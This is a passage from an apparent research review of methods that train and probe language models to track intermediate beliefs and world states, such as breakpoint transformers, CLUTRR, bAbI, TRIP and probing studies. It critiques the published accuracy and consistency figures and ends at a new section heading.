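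Wang and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 1,000 questions per task. Two tasks ask whether a practice complies with the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or its AI Act. MedQA has medical exam questions, and FOLIO has logic problems. The table shows average accuracy on the final answer.

| Training labels | GDPR | AI Act | MedQA | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
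| Final answer only | 77.2% | 53.1% | 79.1% | 65.8% |
| Teacher's trace, then the answer | 76.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% | 66.4% |
| Sub-questions without earlier answers | 71.4% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Sub-questions with earlier answers (DAIS) | 79.9% | 58.9% | 81.5% | 68.4% |

DAIS does best on all four tasks, though its gain on FOLIO is only about four more correct answers on 200 test questions. Training on the same sub-questions without the earlier answers works less well than training on the final answer alone. The earlier answers also have to match the question. When Wang and colleagues swapped in mismatched ones, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% on MedQA, below the 84.5% it scored with no intermediate labels.

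A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are correct. One of the GDPR examples concerns Meta's Irish subsidiary, which stored user passwords without encryption and did not report or document a related breach. The final label, "prohibit", is right. The intermediate label lists violations of Articles 32, 33 and 34, but the regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024), found infringements of Articles 5, 32 and 33. The label therefore omits Article 5 and adds Article 34, the duty to inform the people affected. Whether the list came from the teacher or from fields already in the dataset, the model learns a wrong intermediate answer alongside a correct final one.

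Filtering also removes every question the teacher never answers correctly, so the training set probably loses some of its hardest cases. Wang and colleagues list this bias among their limitations, along with invented evidence in the labels. They do not claim that the intermediate answers are faithful, and they measure only whether training on them improves the final answer.

### Labels from what an agent sees next

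An agent that acts in an environment can get some of its labels by looking. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, used this idea in May 2026 for ReBel, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward rather than by correct examples). At each step, the agent writes down its beliefs, some brief reasoning and an action. The training program then compares the beliefs with the next observation and pays a reward:

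reward = beliefs that the observation confirms / beliefs that it can check

Suppose the agent has five beliefs about a kitchen. If opening a drawer makes three of them checkable and two of those are right, the reward is 2/3. The two unchecked beliefs don't count against the agent. The program stores some unchecked beliefs and scores them if a later observation shows whether they were right.

Nobody has to label the beliefs the agent writes during reinforcement learning, but the agent first trains on several hundred expert examples that include written beliefs (390 for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores), mainly to learn the format. After this first stage alone, it completes 3.6% of the ALFWorld tasks. The full method reaches 93.2%, compared with 72.8% for a standard method that rewards only the outcome.

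Most of that improvement comes from changes other than checking beliefs. In a separate comparison that gave every version the same initial training, the outcome-only method completed 60.9% of the tasks. Asking the agent to write down its beliefs raised this to 78.1%, comparing actions taken under the same beliefs raised it to 93.0%, and rewarding correct beliefs raised it to 96.9%. With 128 test tasks, the last gain amounts to five tasks, and the full method's results varied by about four points between runs.

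The remaining errors are those the agent never has occasion to discover. If it wrongly believes that cabinet 4 is empty, it has no reason to open the cabinet, so it never makes the observation that would correct the belief. Storing unchecked beliefs doesn't solve this, because the method, as Tang, Li and colleagues define it, stores only propositions the agent believes.

Correct predictions also aren't necessary for success. In one of their examples, the agent has to put a clean mug in a coffee machine. Before going there, it predicts that it will find apples, bread, forks and other mugs on the machine. It finds nothing, repeats much the same prediction twice, and still completes the task.

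### What people would add, and what it would cost

People rarely write intermediate labels by hand because there are so many of them. At five seconds per truth value, labelling the bAbI training set would take more than 970 hours, or about 24 working weeks. TRIP has 36,600 physical state labels, about a twentieth as many, and Storks and colleagues still call the work "a substantial effort". Richardson and colleagues list the cost of annotation as a limitation of their method. A program can also produce a new training set overnight if researchers change the propositions.

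Human labels are not always better, either. Sinha and colleagues asked crowd workers to solve CLUTRR stories in limited time. The workers were right more than 70% of the time with up to three facts, but only 40% to 50% with more. Trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. For long chains of family relations, then, a program is more reliable than hurried workers, and it costs far less than trained annotators.

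Human annotators are most useful where the rules fail, as with Tom's bicycle or Clara's uncle. They can mark a proposition unknown when the text leaves it open, and change a label when a later sentence corrects an earlier one. Several annotators can also show where readers differ. If three out of five think the bicycle is gone, keeping all five answers preserves a disagreement that a single label of "true" or "false" would hide.

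Researchers could keep the synthetic annotations for training and have people label only a small sample of ordinary prose, then count how often the rules give a different label. With 1,000 propositions from separate passages, they could measure a 5% disagreement rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

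## How accurate and consistent are the trained beliefs?

*Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (2022) reports that its best breakpoint model gave the right truth value for about 96% of propositions in family stories of the lengths seen in training, and that breakpoint models averaged 98.5% on bAbI stories. The beliefs still contradicted one another in a quarter of those family stories and in nearly all longer ones. The models were small versions of T5, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a current model, so these results don't show what the method could achieve now.

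### Accuracy on family stories and simulated rooms

Richardson and colleagues trained their CLUTRR model on 13,000 family stories with two to five facts each and tested it on stories with two to eight. They tested the bAbI model on new stories of the same kind it was trained on. Both models judged about ten propositions at each breakpoint. The table shows the share of propositions that each type of model judged correctly, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

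| Model | CLUTRR | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 41.6% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Multi-pass T5 | 81.9% | 99.1% |
| Breakpoint model | 85.2% | 98.5% |

On CLUTRR, the breakpoint model beat the slower multi-pass model by 3.3 points, and neither model's results varied by more than about 0.3 points between runs. With 60% of the training stories, the breakpoint model did about as well as the multi-pass model did with all of them.

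On bAbI, the breakpoint model is 0.6 points behind. Each story has around 200 truth values, so this gap means the average story contains three wrong beliefs instead of two.

The 85.2% for CLUTRR is an average over short and long stories. In the best training run, the breakpoint model got 95.7% of propositions right in stories with two to five facts, which were the lengths it had trained on, but only 69.2% in longer stories.

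### Why a quarter of the stories contain a contradiction

Accuracy counts each proposition separately, so it doesn't show whether the beliefs fit together. The contradiction rate (ρ) does, by counting the stories in which they break a constraint. Richardson and colleagues check each CLUTRR story against about 15 constraints, which a program derives from the kinship rules. One of them reads:

If "Derrick is the father of Lisa" is true after sentence 2, and "Qiana is the wife of Derrick" is true after sentence 3, then "Qiana is the mother of Lisa" is true after sentence 3.

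A program checks the constraint by looking up the model's beliefs about the three propositions. The model breaks the constraint only if it marks the first two true but not the third. A story counts as contradictory whether it has one broken constraint or ten.

In stories of familiar length, the best breakpoint model had a contradiction rate of 25.9%, against 32.1% for the best multi-pass model. This may seem high for a model that is right 95.7% of the time, but a story contains many judgements. A story with three sentences and ten propositions per breakpoint has 30. If errors were independent, the probability of getting them all right would be

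0.957³⁰ ≈ 0.27

so 73% of such stories would contain at least one wrong belief. For 95% of them to be free of errors, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.8%.

The measured rate is much lower than 73%, probably for two reasons. First, errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads who Derrick is will get several of his relations wrong in the same story, so the errors are concentrated in fewer stories. Second, many errors break no constraint. If the model marks "Qiana is the wife of Derrick" as unknown, the constraint above no longer applies. Richardson and colleagues do not report how much each of these contributes.

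The contradiction rate understates how many stories contain errors. As long as the rules themselves don't conflict, every contradictory story contains at least one wrong belief, but a story without contradictions can still contain many. A low rate therefore means little unless accuracy is also high. For example, a model that answered "unknown" to everything would have a contradiction rate of zero, because constraints of this kind apply only once the model has marked something true or false.

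The bAbI results show that accuracy and consistency can differ widely. At 98.5% accuracy, with 200 independent judgements per story, only about 5% of stories would be free of errors. Yet Richardson and colleagues report near-perfect consistency, without giving a figure, even though each story has about 123 constraints. This is probably because the model's mistakes are consistent with one another. Suppose its beliefs wrongly include Fred having picked up the milk. If that error persists from sentence to sentence, and the model's beliefs also include nobody else having the milk, they satisfy every rule about possession.

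Contradictions are still a useful warning, because a program can find them without having the right answers. Anyone with the kinship rules could run the CLUTRR model on new, unlabelled stories of familiar length and find that about a quarter of its belief states must contain an error. The check wouldn't identify which belief is wrong, and it would miss mistakes that don't contradict the model's other beliefs, like the one about the milk.

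### Stories longer than those in training

An *out-of-distribution test* uses inputs that differ in kind or length from the training data. For CLUTRR, these inputs are the stories with more than five facts. The table compares the best run of each model.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar lengths | ρ, familiar lengths | Accuracy, longer stories | ρ, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-pass T5 | 94.5% | 32.1% | 61.7% | 96.2% |
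| Breakpoint model | 95.7% | 25.9% | 69.2% | 97.6% |

The longest test stories have only three more facts than the longest training stories, but the breakpoint model's share of wrong beliefs rises from about 4% to 31%. At that rate, a story with seven sentences and 70 judgements has more than 20 wrong beliefs, which helps explain why the model's beliefs break a rule somewhere in almost every story.

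Richardson and colleagues write that their breakpoint model's consistency, measured by ρ, is "7.5% higher" than the baseline's. But 7.5 points is the gap between the two models' accuracies on longer stories, 69.2% and 61.7%. On ρ, the breakpoint model does slightly worse on those stories, at 97.6% against 96.2%. A difference of 1.4 points between single runs is too small to rank the models, but it does not support the claim that breakpoint training makes beliefs more consistent in longer stories. The breakpoint model is more consistent only on stories of lengths seen in training, by about 6 points.

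Richardson and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that this type of test remains a significant challenge, even though richer supervision was meant to help with it. They suspect that the encoder's bidirectional attention contributes, because it helps a model learn patterns that happen to hold in the training stories. The number of breakpoints may also matter. During training, the added attention layer never combined information from more than about five breakpoints, and a story with eight facts requires it to handle more.

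### What belief training does to the answers

Training a model on beliefs as well as answers neither hurt nor improved its accuracy in answering CLUTRR questions. Richardson and colleagues trained two models of the same size on family stories with two or three facts, one on answers alone and the other, the breakpoint model, on answers and beliefs. They then tested both on stories with up to ten facts. Both models got 99.8% of the answers right at familiar lengths. On longer stories, the model trained on answers alone got 75.1% and the breakpoint model got 74.8%, a difference within the variation between runs.

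On bAbI, the breakpoint model answered 94.9% of questions about familiar stories correctly, compared with 97.3% for the model trained on answers alone. Its share of wrong answers was nearly twice as high, at 5.1% compared with 2.7%, though the paper calls the drop "a mere 2% degradation". Part of the drop may come from the order of training, since this model learned to answer questions only after it had finished learning beliefs.

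The hard bAbI test has 3,000 questions that combine skills the model learned separately. One of them asks where John is. In the story, Daniel and Jeff go to the office, and in the next sentence "they" travel on. Eight sentences later, John gives a football to Daniel. The reader has to work out who "they" are, follow Daniel to the cinema, and infer that John is there too because he handed Daniel the football. The training stories contain both pronouns and handovers, but not in this combination.

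Here the breakpoint model did slightly better, with 70.5% against 69.1%, or about 43 more correct answers out of 3,000. Some of this gain could be luck, since each model had three runs and results varied by up to 0.8 points. Both models still get about three in ten of these questions wrong.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

TRIP is the best test of what inspection adds because it scores the model's verdict together with its reasons. The model must pick the implausible story from a pair, then identify the two conflicting sentences and report the physical states that make them conflict. In one story, for example, Ann unplugs the telephone in one sentence and hears it ring in another.

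The breakpoint model identified the right story in 80.6% of test cases. In 53.8% it also named the right sentences, and in 32.4% it got the physical states right as well. Richardson and colleagues describe the second and third figures as if they were shares of the cases that passed the previous step, but they also say they follow the evaluation of Storks and colleagues, who define all three scores as shares of all test cases. On that definition, when the model identified the right story, it also named the right sentences 67% of the time, and got both the sentences and the physical states right 40% of the time.

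The model gives the right verdict in about 81 of every 100 cases, but in about 48 of those 81 its stated reasons are at least partly wrong. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell these cases from the ones with correct reasons.

Storks and colleagues use a strict scoring rule. The model must report at least one relevant state in each of the conflicting sentences, and every such state it reports must be correct. A model fails if it correctly reports that the telephone has no power but wrongly reports that the telephone is also in pieces, so a failure doesn't prove that the verdict was a guess. The breakpoint model could also pass with a guessed verdict, because it produces its verdict and its physical states from different inputs.

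The breakpoint model scored higher than the 2021 baseline from Storks and colleagues by 7.7 points on verdicts, 34.7 on sentences and 23.3 on states. The abstract gives the gains on sentences and states as "23-32%", which understates the gain on sentences.

The baseline experiments also showed that training for the right verdict can make the reasons worse. When Storks and colleagues trained a system on physical states, conflicting sentences and verdicts together, it got 75.2% of the verdicts right on validation stories but gave fully correct reasons in only 0.9% of cases. When they removed the verdict loss, verdict accuracy fell slightly, to 73.6%, but the share of cases with fully correct reasons rose to 10.6%. They suggest that the verdict loss may push the system towards superficial patterns in the text. A model trained only on verdicts got 97% of them right, far more than the breakpoint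 model, but gave no reasons to check.

Later systems did much better on verdicts, which suggests that inspectable models don't have to give up a lot of accuracy. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (Zhang, Storks and colleagues, 2023) compared the breakpoint model with CGLI, a rival system from 2022, and with FCGLI-HAR, the paper's own extension of CGLI. FCGLI-HAR picks the implausible story first, then the conflicting sentences, and deletes the text it no longer needs after each decision. It predicts the physical states last, from the remaining text. The final column of the table is the number of fully correct cases divided by the number of correct verdicts.

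| System | Right verdict | Right sentences too | Right states too | Right verdicts with fully correct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (2021) | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 12% |
| Breakpoint model (2022) | 80.6% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 40% |
| CGLI (2022) | 94.1% | 77.3% | 28.0% | 30% |
| FCGLI-HAR (2023) | 94.3% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 44% |

FCGLI-HAR gives far more correct verdicts than the breakpoint model, but the share of them with fully correct reasons is only slightly higher. Because it gives its verdict before it predicts any physical states, those states can only justify the verdict afterwards.

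Zhang and colleagues also tried prompting OpenAI's InstructGPT with four worked examples instead of training it. When they asked for the verdict, the sentences and the states in separate prompts, it got 70.9% of the verdicts right and gave fully correct reasons in 7.1% of cases. Asking for all three in order, with the verdict first, raised the rate of fully correct reasons to 23.9% and hardly changed the accuracy of the verdicts. How often a model gives good reasons therefore depends heavily on how it is prompted.

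### Newer models on the same kinds of story

*Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the CLUTRR experiments, but it tests only final answers. Chen and Ma had five models write a trace for each story and then name the relation between two people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 89.2% right when the answer took two or three steps and 59.9% when it took eight to ten. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86.8% to 56.9%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

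These percentages are not comparable with the 85.2% for beliefs in 2022, because a model chooses the relation from 21 possibilities, while a belief has only three possible values.

Chen and Ma also tested how much of the decline comes from individual steps that break a kinship rule, which is similar to what the contradiction rate measures. Their program compares each step in the trace with a table of rules, corrects a step that breaks one, and has the model continue from there. On the longest chains, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 59.9% to 75.1%, and that of Qwen 3.5, a small model with 4 billion parameters, from 19.1% to 61.9%. Many of the wrong answers on long chains therefore began with a mistake in a single step that a rule table can catch.

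Other mistakes happen when the model reads the story. *Attention at Absolute Zero* adds to a 7-billion-parameter language model a component that combines relations. The component makes almost no mistakes when it receives the relations in symbolic form, but the system got only 64.6% of the test stories right when the language model had to extract them from the text. The highest score the paper found for a frontier reasoning model on this test was 73.2%. Richardson and colleagues do not separate reading errors from reasoning errors in this way, so it is unclear which caused most of the wrong beliefs in longer stories.

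Some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) excludes CLUTRR questions whose labeled answer isn't the only one possible in a real family, including those that depend on step-relatives or in-laws. Google's Gemma-3-27B, given the facts as a list, correctly answered all 330 questions in a strict subset where the label holds even if some siblings are half-siblings. But these questions need only two facts each, so they don't show how well the model would do on long chains of facts with equally clear labels.

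The nearest recent test for TRIP is in Italian and Basque. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) gave several open models three worked examples and asked them to judge one story at a time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, judged 87.6% of the 356 Italian stories correctly. Its published scores for sentences and states, 65.3% and 36.4%, cover only the 239 implausible stories.

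The breakdown by type of story allows a fair comparison. The model recognised about 220 of the 239 implausible stories, and named the right sentences in 156 of them and also the right physical state in 87. So about 40% of its right verdicts on these stories had fully correct reasons, the same share as for the breakpoint model. The tests differ in language, format and number of physical attributes, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, this model also gave many right verdicts without the right reasons, even though it is almost a hundred times larger than the T5 version that Richardson and colleagues used for CLUTRR.

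The model did worst when the only thing wrong with a story was the order of its sentences. In one example, George puts a glass in the microwave and then fills it with water. Each sentence is plausible on its own, so a reader notices the problem only by keeping track of where the glass is. The model gave fully correct reasons for 25% of the stories with misordered sentences, compared with 47% of those in which one sentence had been replaced.

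### Following objects in more natural stories

The bAbI stories are bare lists of movements. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used stories closer to ordinary prose and compared language models with people. In one story, Lila is tidying her room. She puts a postcard in a drawer, where she notices a letter. She moves the postcard to a box and the letter to a bag, then takes a sip of water. The task is to say where the letter is.

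Forty-eight native English speakers had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they had to name the place themselves, they were right 75.3% of the time, with accuracy falling from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects in three places. When they could choose between two options, they averaged 79.3%. More objects and moves made the task harder, but how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. These averages somewhat overstate human accuracy because they exclude participants who scored below 50%, though the time limits had the opposite effect.

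Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, had no training on belief labels for these stories, but they were right almost every time, even with four objects in four places. Replacing the objects with invented words, such as "pothlard" for "postcard", or with absurd ones, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the models were evidently not just guessing from which objects usually go in which containers.

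Drożdż and Heilbron also report that a model with 410 million parameters, about half the size of the larger T5 in the breakpoint experiments, was as accurate as their human readers. This finding is less secure because the test was easier than answering a question. The researchers compared the probabilities that each small model gave to two continuations of the story, one in which the character picks up the object from the right place and one in which she does so from a wrong place.

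In some of the published examples, the wrong continuation names a place that never appears in the story. After Mia moves a key from a drawer to a bag, for instance, the wrong continuation has her pick it up from a box. A model could reject that continuation just because "box" is new, without knowing where the key is. When models had to name the place themselves, small models' results were much less impressive. OLMo 2, a family of open models, scored 55.3% with 1 billion parameters and 65.6% with 13 billion, both below the human average. Only the 32-billion-parameter version beat that average, at 93.5%.

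The stories are also less natural than they look. A program fills templates with 6 names, 12 objects and 4 containers, and each story is only a few sentences long. Only the locations of objects change, so the stories leave out other kinds of change, such as a telephone losing power. Each test covers one object at the end of the story, so it gives no belief state for earlier sentences and no contradiction rate. Drożdż and Heilbron do not claim that their results extend to understanding stories in general, and they point out that much larger models still do worse than people at finding plot holes in longer fiction.

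## Do models track state without being taught, and does teaching change what is inside?

Breakpoint training needs hundreds of thousands of labels, which would be unnecessary if models already kept track of the situation in a text. In 2021, Li and colleagues found some evidence that models do this, by recovering parts of the situation from the hidden states of models trained only to produce text.

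### World states in models trained only on text

Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions written by people, such as "throw out the orange beaker". TextWorld is a program that generates text adventures with rooms, doors, keys and chests. They trained T5 and a similar model, BART, to continue these texts, without any labels for what a beaker contained or where a key was.

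They then left the models unchanged and trained a probe on their hidden states. To find the final contents of the third beaker, the probe averages the vectors for the opening words about that beaker ("the third beaker has 2 red"), multiplies the result by a learned matrix, and picks the description that fits best. These words come before the instructions, but the encoders are bidirectional, so the vectors can reflect what happens to the beaker later.

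The probe is deliberately limited to weighting and adding the numbers it receives, so it should not be able to work out the effect of an instruction itself. If it correctly predicts that the third beaker ended up empty, the model has probably worked that out. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same probe on a network with random parameters, and also tried two rules that use no model.

| Method | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single entities | TextWorld, whole states |
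|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a random network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume nothing changes | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's vectors clearly contain some information about the final state, because the probe got 14.3% of whole Alchemy states right and the alternatives got almost none. The advantage is much smaller for single beakers, because an instruction affects at most two of them and assuming that nothing changes is right 62.7% of the time. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that later research traced most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases.

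The errors fit this explanation. For BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers whose contents stayed the same and 44.6% of those whose contents changed. When it was wrong, it always predicted that the beaker was either unchanged or empty. The error rate also rose with the number of instructions, from 11.3% after one to 33.4% after four. So the probe found a partial record of the state, which was least reliable for the changes that state tracking is meant to capture.

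### Why a good probe score doesn't show use

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Each test text assigns six tasks to six named entities, adds some distracting words, and then asks for one entity's task. At the end of its training, the model got 272 of 400 questions wrong. In 225 of those cases, a probe on the hidden states picked the right task, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

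Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a small example that a model can answer wrongly even when its output scores contain enough information to identify the right answer. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, because 0 is the highest score, but anyone who sees the score for B can tell which answer is right. So when a model answers wrongly, we can't conclude that it had the right answer and lost it on the way to the output.

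They also trained one classifier on the final hidden states and another on the output scores. On the fully trained model's errors, the hidden-state classifier was not detectably more accurate than the other. This is a weak test, since the classifiers got only 14% and 18% of those cases right.

Low probe scores are ambiguous too. Li and colleagues recovered 7.6% of whole Alchemy states from BART with a simple probe, and 53.5% when they trained a full BART decoder to write out the state from the same vectors. The vectors may hold much of the state in a form that a simple probe cannot use. But a decoder is powerful enough to follow instructions, so it may have computed some of the states itself.

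To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it or examine the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues changed it in T5, using two texts about the same beakers. One text ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with the matching vectors from the second text. If the model uses these vectors, it should then treat both beakers as empty. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4%.

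Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, tested BART's behaviour and found much less evidence that it uses state information. They gave it 100 Alchemy texts and checked whether the next instruction it considered most likely was possible (pouring from an empty beaker, for example, is not). BART chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% expected from random choice. The two results are compatible, because a model can respond to a change in its vectors and still make poor use of them when choosing among many instructions.

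### Looking up the answer when the question comes

Tang and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether larger models keep a running record at all. Each text in their study lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The main models were CodeLlama-13B (2023) and Llama-3.1-70B (2024).

A model with a running record should have the location of every object ready by the end, whichever box the question is about. A model that looks things up only when asked would have just the contents of that box. Tang and colleagues trained probes for both on the vector of the final "the". For objects that the text had mentioned, CodeLlama's results were:

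| What the probe has to predict | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, each object is in | below 30% | about 12% |
| Whether each object is in the box in question | almost 90% | about 50% |

So at that point the probe could find the contents of the requested box but not the locations of objects in general. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The model might have kept a full record and dropped most of it once it knew which box mattered. To check this, Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop after the last instruction, before the question begins, and got worse results there. They also probed for each box's contents at the point where an instruction mentions the box. These probes were 88% accurate for CodeLlama, but mostly because they were right about the many objects that were not in the box. They found only 29% of the objects that were in it, compared with 63%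 at the end of the question. Only 13% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were really there, compared with 57% at the end of the question.

The model seems to process the instructions in parallel. If it had worked through them in order after reading the question, layer by layer, earlier layers should have reflected earlier contents of the box. But the probes for earlier contents did best in about the same layers as those for the final contents.

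This shortcut causes predictable mistakes. When an object is removed in a text, the model attaches a kind of tag to the object's name, which makes it less likely to mention that object when asked about any box. This works in the original benchmark because no object appears in two boxes. Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which a pill is in both Box 0 and Box 3 and someone removes it from Box 0. CodeLlama then omitted the pill from the contents of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and Llama in 27%. A model that kept a record of each box would not make this mistake. Erasing the tag in a single layer restored the missing object in nearly three quarters of these cases.

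A related mistake was leaving out an object that had been removed and then put in another box. CodeLlama did this 62% of the time and Llama 1% of the time. Larger models may therefore have better methods for tracking some changes, even without a full record.

The evidence against a running record has two weaknesses. First, the models often failed the task in the format Tang and colleagues used for the probes. After a single change to the box in question, CodeLlama listed its exact contents 5% of the time and Llama 29%, partly because the unfinished sentence they had to complete makes it awkward to say that a box is empty. With two worked examples, Llama got 91%, so it might track the boxes better in that format. Second, the probes were simple and read a single position, so they would miss a record that the model spreads over many words or stores in a more complicated form.

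Transformers can learn to track changes when a task requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to predict where each object ends up after a series of rearrangements. Drożdż and Heilbron report that these models learned a structured method for combining the steps. Tang and colleagues suspect that the box texts don't encourage such tracking because the texts name the objects directly, so a model can find most answers by matching names.

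The trace experiments with Gemma-3 27B also suggest that models work out an answer when they need it. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports that probes could find the answer earlier when the prompt told the model to choose one before estimating a probability.

A model with ordinary training may therefore have no belief state at the end of each sentence, because no question has required one yet. Training on labels at that point pushes the model to compute one.

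### Planners that write down the state

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) compared models that learned to write only the actions in a plan with models that also wrote out the full state after every action. All were versions of gemma2-9b, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. The tasks were Blocksworld, where the model builds a given stack from three to five blocks, moving one at a time, and a simplified version of Logistics, where it delivers three or four packages by aeroplane. Each state is a list of true propositions, such as which block is on which.

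The training plans came from three sources. The first, a random walk, picks possible actions at random and uses the state where it ends as the goal. The second, random walk++, is a version that never returns to an earlier state, so it covers more situations. The third is a conventional planning program, whose plans Emami and colleagues call optimal. The table shows averages over three training runs, tested on 166 new problems in each domain.

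| Domain and training plans | Goals reached, actions only | Goals reached, with states | Plans with only valid actions, with states | Plans with a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, random walk | 97% | 75% | 82% | 15% |
| Blocksworld, random walk++ | 99% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Blocksworld, optimal | 100% | 92% | 95% | 3% |
| Logistics, random walk | 100% | 5% | 97% | 3% |
| Logistics, random walk++ | 100% | 2% | 63% | 29% |
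| Logistics, optimal | 99% | 98% | 100% | 1% |

In Logistics with random walks, writing down the state cut the share of goals reached from 100% to 5%. The model still tracked the packages correctly and moved them according to the rules, with a wrong state in only 3% of its plans and only valid actions in 97%, but it rarely got them to their destinations. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, a 2026 audit of such training, notes that many methods rely on the expectation that an agent that predicts changes more accurately will also act more effectively, but in Logistics, good predictions were not enough.

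The collapse probably had more to do with the amount of training than with writing states. The states make each plan much longer, and Emami and colleagues suggest that the model therefore needs more training text to reach the same level. They had discarded most of the random-walk plans to make the datasets equal in size, cutting those for Logistics from 81,000 to about 16,200. When they added some of the discarded plans to the state-writing models' training data, those models reached 97% of goals on average. The models that wrote only actions had averaged 99.2% without the extra plans. Writing states therefore brought no gain in these tests, although there was almost no room for one.

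Emami and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states to tell valid next actions from invalid ones, using all possible actions at a random point in each plan. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of valid actions that a probe identifies with the share of actions it labels valid that actually are. A perfect probe scores 1.0, and one that labels every action invalid scores 0, even though it would often be more than 90% accurate.

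The probes reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 by the middle layers, whether or not the model wrote states. This shows that a model can learn to separate valid from invalid actions without any labels for the state. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so we can learn little from them about whether writing states improves that ability. Emami and colleagues report no probes of gemma2-9b before this training, so it is unclear how much of the ability was new.

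A second set of probes tested for the state itself. They detected almost perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which, even though a planner needs to know this. Emami and colleagues report these results only for models that did not write states, so the study doesn't show whether writing states improves a model's internal record of them.

Running the missing probes would not fully settle the question, because a higher probe score for the model that writes states might just reflect an easier task. That model can read the previous state in its own text and needs to work out only the effect of the latest action, while a model that writes only actions has to track the changes from the beginning.

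Probes can also find information in a planner that its performance doesn't reflect. The model trained on random walks reached none of the goals in Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks, but probes could still tell valid actions from invalid ones. The model trained on optimal plans had excellent probe scores, but it gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one in only about 9% of test plans on familiar problems. That isn't necessarily a fault, since optimal plans never teach a model to consider valid but pointless actions. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the planners use the information the probes found.

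### What labels add

Toshniwal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of models with and without state labels. They trained BART on the Alchemy texts again, but also taught it to write out the contents of the beakers. One version learned this as a separate task, and another sometimes had to write the state before the next instruction.

| Training | Single beakers right | Whole states right | Possible next instruction |
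|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| State as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| State sometimes before the instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

Most of the apparent gain from 7.6% to 57.8% could come from a better readout rather than a change in what the model represents. The 7.6% comes from Li and colleagues' simple probe, while the 57.8% comes from BART's own decoder after training on states. Li and colleagues had already got 53.5% from a model trained without state labels by training a separate decoder to write out the state.

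The last column is better evidence that the labels changed the model, because it compares all three versions on the same task without a probe. Even the version that learned to write states as a separate task did much better than the one trained on text alone. With only 100 test texts, the difference between 70% and 74% means little, but an improvement of more than 20 points is unlikely to be chance.

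Other kinds of training seem to teach models mainly to express what they could already track. Drożdż and Heilbron compared OLMo 2 models before and after training to follow instructions. The training raised accuracy at naming an object's location by up to 52 points. It did not make the models better at assigning a higher probability to the right continuation of a story than to a wrong one, and the smallest model's score on that test fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* reports that training taught models to update their beliefs coherently in the game Twenty Questions. But it measured this by the probability the models gave to the right answer, so it doesn't show what changed inside them either.

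Labels let developers choose which propositions a model reports and where, but it is unclear how much of a breakpoint model's accuracy comes from better tracking in the encoder and how much from a better readout. The ablations of the 2022 model don't separate the two, because each one involved retraining the encoder. Researchers could separate them by training the same readout once with the encoder frozen and once with it free to change. If the frozen version did just as well, the labels would have taught the model only to report information it already had.

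Probing the encoder before and after training would also help, but researchers would have to train a new probe each time. Training can move information to a different place in the vectors, so an old probe may fail even if nothing is lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that old and new probes can lead to different conclusions about the same training. It would be most informative to probe propositions that had no labels in training. If training on who has the apple also made it easier to read the apple's location from the vectors, the model would have learned more about the situation than the labels contained.

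## Does the answer depend on the reported beliefs?

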